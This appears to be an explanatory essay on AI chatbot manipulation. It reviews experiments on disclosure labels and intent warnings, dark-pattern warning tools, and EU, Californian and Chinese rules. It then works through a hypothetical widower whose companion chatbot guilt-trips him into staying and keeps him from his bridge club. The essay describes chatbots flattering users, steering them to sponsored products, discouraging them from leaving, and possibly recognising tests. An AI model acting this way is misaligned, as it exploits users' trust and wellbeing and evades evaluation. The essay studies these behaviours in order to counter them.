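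The likely reason is that participants didn't need the label to know they were talking to an AI. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% or 99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. Labels may be more useful where the source is less obvious, as with a fake photograph or a voice on the telephone. They also have uses besides helping people resist persuasion, such as keeping them from confiding in a machine they mistake for a person.

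### Warnings about what the AI is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave a third group both the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions. These participants learned which position the chatbot would argue for, how it would argue, and that it had been told to conceal its aim. The chatbot then moved them by only 6.3 points. They also argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

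All three groups knew that a campaign had sent the chatbot, so knowing this was not enough to protect them. The experiment cannot show whether the warning worked because it described the method, revealed the order to conceal the aim, or made the purpose impossible to overlook.

A much vaguer warning had a similar effect in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that language models make mistakes, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. Everyone then talked to a chatbot instructed to change their view on a political question. Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in views by 48%. In the second experiment, also telling people which side the chatbot would take gave no detectable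 extra protection.

A browser or a school could give a general warning without the deployer's help, because nobody has to find out what a particular chatbot is doing. Disclosing a chatbot's instructions requires an honest deployer, and a fraudster would lie. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Few companies would make them voluntarily, because participants who saw the instructions supported stronger penalties against the campaign.

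Warnings have two main drawbacks. First, people might come to distrust AI altogether. Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust, but their participants saw the warning only once. Second, a warning can weaken honest persuasion as well as manipulation. The chatbot in the British experiment argued with facts and evidence, so the warning may have stopped some reasonable people from learning something. A health charity that warned its users in this way might also convince fewer of them to see a doctor. Orchinik and Rand did not test warnings against persuasion for good ends, but they recommend doing so.

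These experiments were about politics, where people expect bias. Disclosure may work less well in shopping. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which fewer than a quarter of participants noticed that a chatbot was steering them towards sponsored products, and labelling the products as sponsored did not significantly reduce the effect.

### Warnings during the conversation

A warning can also appear when the chatbot uses a manipulative tactic. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that names the tactic, highlights the words used and explains what hidden aim they may serve. They had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice without telling them that it was pursuing a harmful aim. People with the interface moved 78% less towards that aim than those without it. They also thought the advice more biased and the chatbot less ethical.

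This is the largest reduction in any of these experiments, but the conditions were favourable because the chatbot always had a harmful aim. The experiment therefore didn't test how people would treat good advice that the interface flagged by mistake. Part of the effect may also come from people simply learning that the chatbot could be manipulative, as in Orchinik and Rand's experiments.

The amount of information shown also matters. Twelve people interviewed about an early version noticed the short tags under the chatbot's messages but rarely used a side panel that listed every tactic so far. Several found the amount of information in it overwhelming, and the researchers removed the panel.

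AI Watchdog's results also favour short warnings. In a trial with 150 people, participants planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that used dark patterns. Without the tool, they followed its slanted recommendations 71.7% of the time. The researchers compared four kinds of help:

- With brief warnings at the moment a pattern appeared, people followed 53.7% of the recommendations.
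- When they also had to write a response to each warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from having no help.
- A briefing about dark patterns beforehand did not significantly reduce compliance, with or without a required response.

Each group had only about 30 people, so a modest benefit from the briefing could have gone unnoticed. A list of tactics may also be harder to use than Orchinik and Rand's plain statement that an AI can have an agenda.

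The participants could flag replies they considered manipulative, but 80% never flagged one containing a dark pattern. They flagged only 4% of the sycophantic replies and followed the sycophantic recommendations 77% of the time. Brief warnings changed what people did, but people didn't report noticing more manipulation. To find out whether a warning protects people, a company therefore can't rely on asking them if they feel manipulated, and users won't complain about most of the flattery.

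### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure users know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act also requires labels on deepfakes and on some AI-generated text about matters of public interest, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC. A voluntary code explains how to comply.

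Article 50 thus requires the kind of label that made no difference to persuasion in the British experiment. It does not require disclosure of a chatbot's purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, under which an advertisement must state who sponsored it and how any personal data was used to target people. That would help against a campaign's chatbot but would do little about a manipulative habit a model acquired in training, since the company has no aim to disclose and may not know about the habit.

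California has gone further in regulating companion chatbots, mostly to protect children. *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (AGORA, 2025) gives all users three main protections: a notice if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, a protocol for conversations about suicide, and a right to sue for at least $1,000 per violation. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break.

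According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging people to use them more, or from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as a slot machine does. The final law has neither rule.

Adam's Law brings back part of this idea for under-18s. From 1 July 2027, companies that let children use their chatbots will have to take reasonable measures to stop them from discouraging breaks, flattering a child excessively, encouraging emotional reliance, or asking a child to buy things to keep the relationship going. By default, a child can talk to a chatbot for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. Companies must assess the risks to children before releasing a new chatbot, and independent auditors will check that they comply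 with the law. The law also deletes SB 243's rules for minors. As worded, it seems to end the three-hour reminder in January 2027, six months before the new limits begin.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services that deal more directly with users' attempts to leave. Emotional companions would have to offer an easy way to exit and stop when the user asked to leave. Providers would not be allowed to aim to replace people's social contacts or to foster dependence.

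| Rule | Whom it protects | Breaks and time limits | Attempts to keep the user talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (applies since August 2026) | All users | None | None |
| California, SB 243 (in force since January 2026) | All users, with extra rules for known minors | Reminder every three hours for known minors | None |
| California, Adam's Law (main duties from July 2027) | Under-18s | One hour at a time and two hours a day by default | Reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from discouraging breaks |
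| China, draft of December 2025 | All users | Reminder after two hours of continuous use | No obstruction when a user wants to leave |

Reminding users that a chatbot is not human could do harm as well as good. In an opinion paper, the researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that regular reminders may distress people who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*. WUWM (2026) reports that they also worry people may confide more after a reminder, although conversations with a chatbot lack the confidentiality of those with a doctor or lawyer.

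A commentary in Tech Policy Press suggests that lawmakers consider limiting reminders to emotional or intimate conversations. If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, reminders could do the most harm in those conversations. Neither side has settled the matter with an experiment. A reminder to take a break seems less risky than a reminder that a companion isn't real, and lawmakers could require only the first.

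### A lonely man and his companion app

Suppose a widower talks to a companion chatbot every evening. When he says goodnight, it often replies that it was about to tell him something, or that it will be lonely without him, and he stays. After a year, he talks to it for three hours a night and has stopped going to his bridge club.

The app may not have caused his isolation. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who used a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day with people who played word games. After three weeks, the chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health. Chatbot users felt a stronger desire for company after one and two weeks, but not after three.

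*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), which reports the four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, found that people who spent more time with a chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after accounting for how they had started. But participants chose how long to talk, so growing loneliness may have led them to use the chatbot more, rather than the reverse. Neither trial can show how three hours of use a night affects someone over a year.

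If manipulation is a capability, in this case the ability to keep people talking when they try to leave, the model's developer is responsible, because the model had this ability before the app company bought access. A test would measure how long people stay after different replies to a goodbye, as De Freitas and colleagues did. But almost any chatbot can hint that it has more to say, so restricting access to the most capable models would not help the user. The developers' capability thresholds would not help either, because they are meant for harm on a far larger scale.

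**Propensity.** The chatbot may have learned to discourage users from leaving, without being told to, because training rewarded long conversations. Whoever chose that reward is answerable, whether that is the model's developer or an app company that trained the model further. A tester could say goodbye to the chatbot several thousand times, sometimes as a user who lives alone, and count the manipulative replies. The company would then change the reward and repeat the test, in case the chatbot had switched to a subtler tactic. The test would catch the hints and the guilt trips, but a chatbot that always said goodnight politely would pass even if the widower still talked to it for three hours.

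**Misuse.** The app company may have written the clinging into the chatbot's instructions, or noticed that it raised revenue and left it in. The company is then responsible, and the evidence is in its records rather than in the model. A regulator would need to see the instructions, the results of the company's experiments and how managers responded to those results. It could then order changes or seek a penalty where the law allows. The developer could also cut off the company's access to the model. But managers can protect themselves by never looking for the problem. A duty to assess risks before release, like the one in Adam's Law, makes that harder, but in California that duty will not cover a widower.

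**Interaction failure.** Now suppose the chatbot never tries to stop him leaving. It is kind, patient and available at midnight, and he gradually comes to feel that the bridge club is too much effort. The app company should still act, because only it can see how his use has changed and redesign the product. It would have to follow consenting users for many months, compare them with similar people who don't use the app, and report the results for lonely people separately. It could then offer limits that users set for themselves, stop sending notifications at night, and have the chatbot ask about the bridge club.

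A warning might not help him much. He already knows that he is talking to an AI, and the warnings that worked concerned strangers' arguments about politics or a single conversation with a new adviser. Telling him that the company earns more when he stays longer would be closer to an intent disclosure, and somebody should test it. He may also have weighed the club against the chatbot and decided he prefers the chatbot. A company that overrode his choice would be treating a grown man like a child, which is a reason to prefer limits he can change himself.

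In three of the four versions, the app company can do the most to help him, though it may profit from doing nothing. A regulator could require every companion app to let users leave without argument, even before anyone knows why a particular chatbot pressures them to stay. That rule would not cover the polite chatbot, and only long-term evidence could show whether a separate rule is needed for it.

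The table applies the same reasoning to manipulation in general.

| Placement | Responsible party | Test | Remedy | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model's developer | Trials with real people before release, using the best-known methods of persuasion | Restricted access, protection of the model's weights, limits on mass messaging | A modestly skilled model that manipulates often |
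| Propensity | Whoever trained the behaviour into the model | Repeated conversations under stated conditions, with separate results for vulnerable users | Different rewards, followed by new tests for subtler tactics | Models that recognise a test; harm without any manipulative reply |
| Misuse | The abuser or deployer, with the developer responsible for refusals and enforcement | Tests of whether the model obeys manipulative instructions; account monitoring; inspection of company records | Usage rules, bans, penalties, disclosure of intent | Open-weight models; companies that avoid finding out |
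| Interaction failure | The deployer, with a regulator where harm is profitable | Long conversations and months of follow-up, with a comparison group | Warnings, time limits, an easy exit, changes to the product | Harm that is hard to tell from free choice, or that only intrusive monitoring would reveal |
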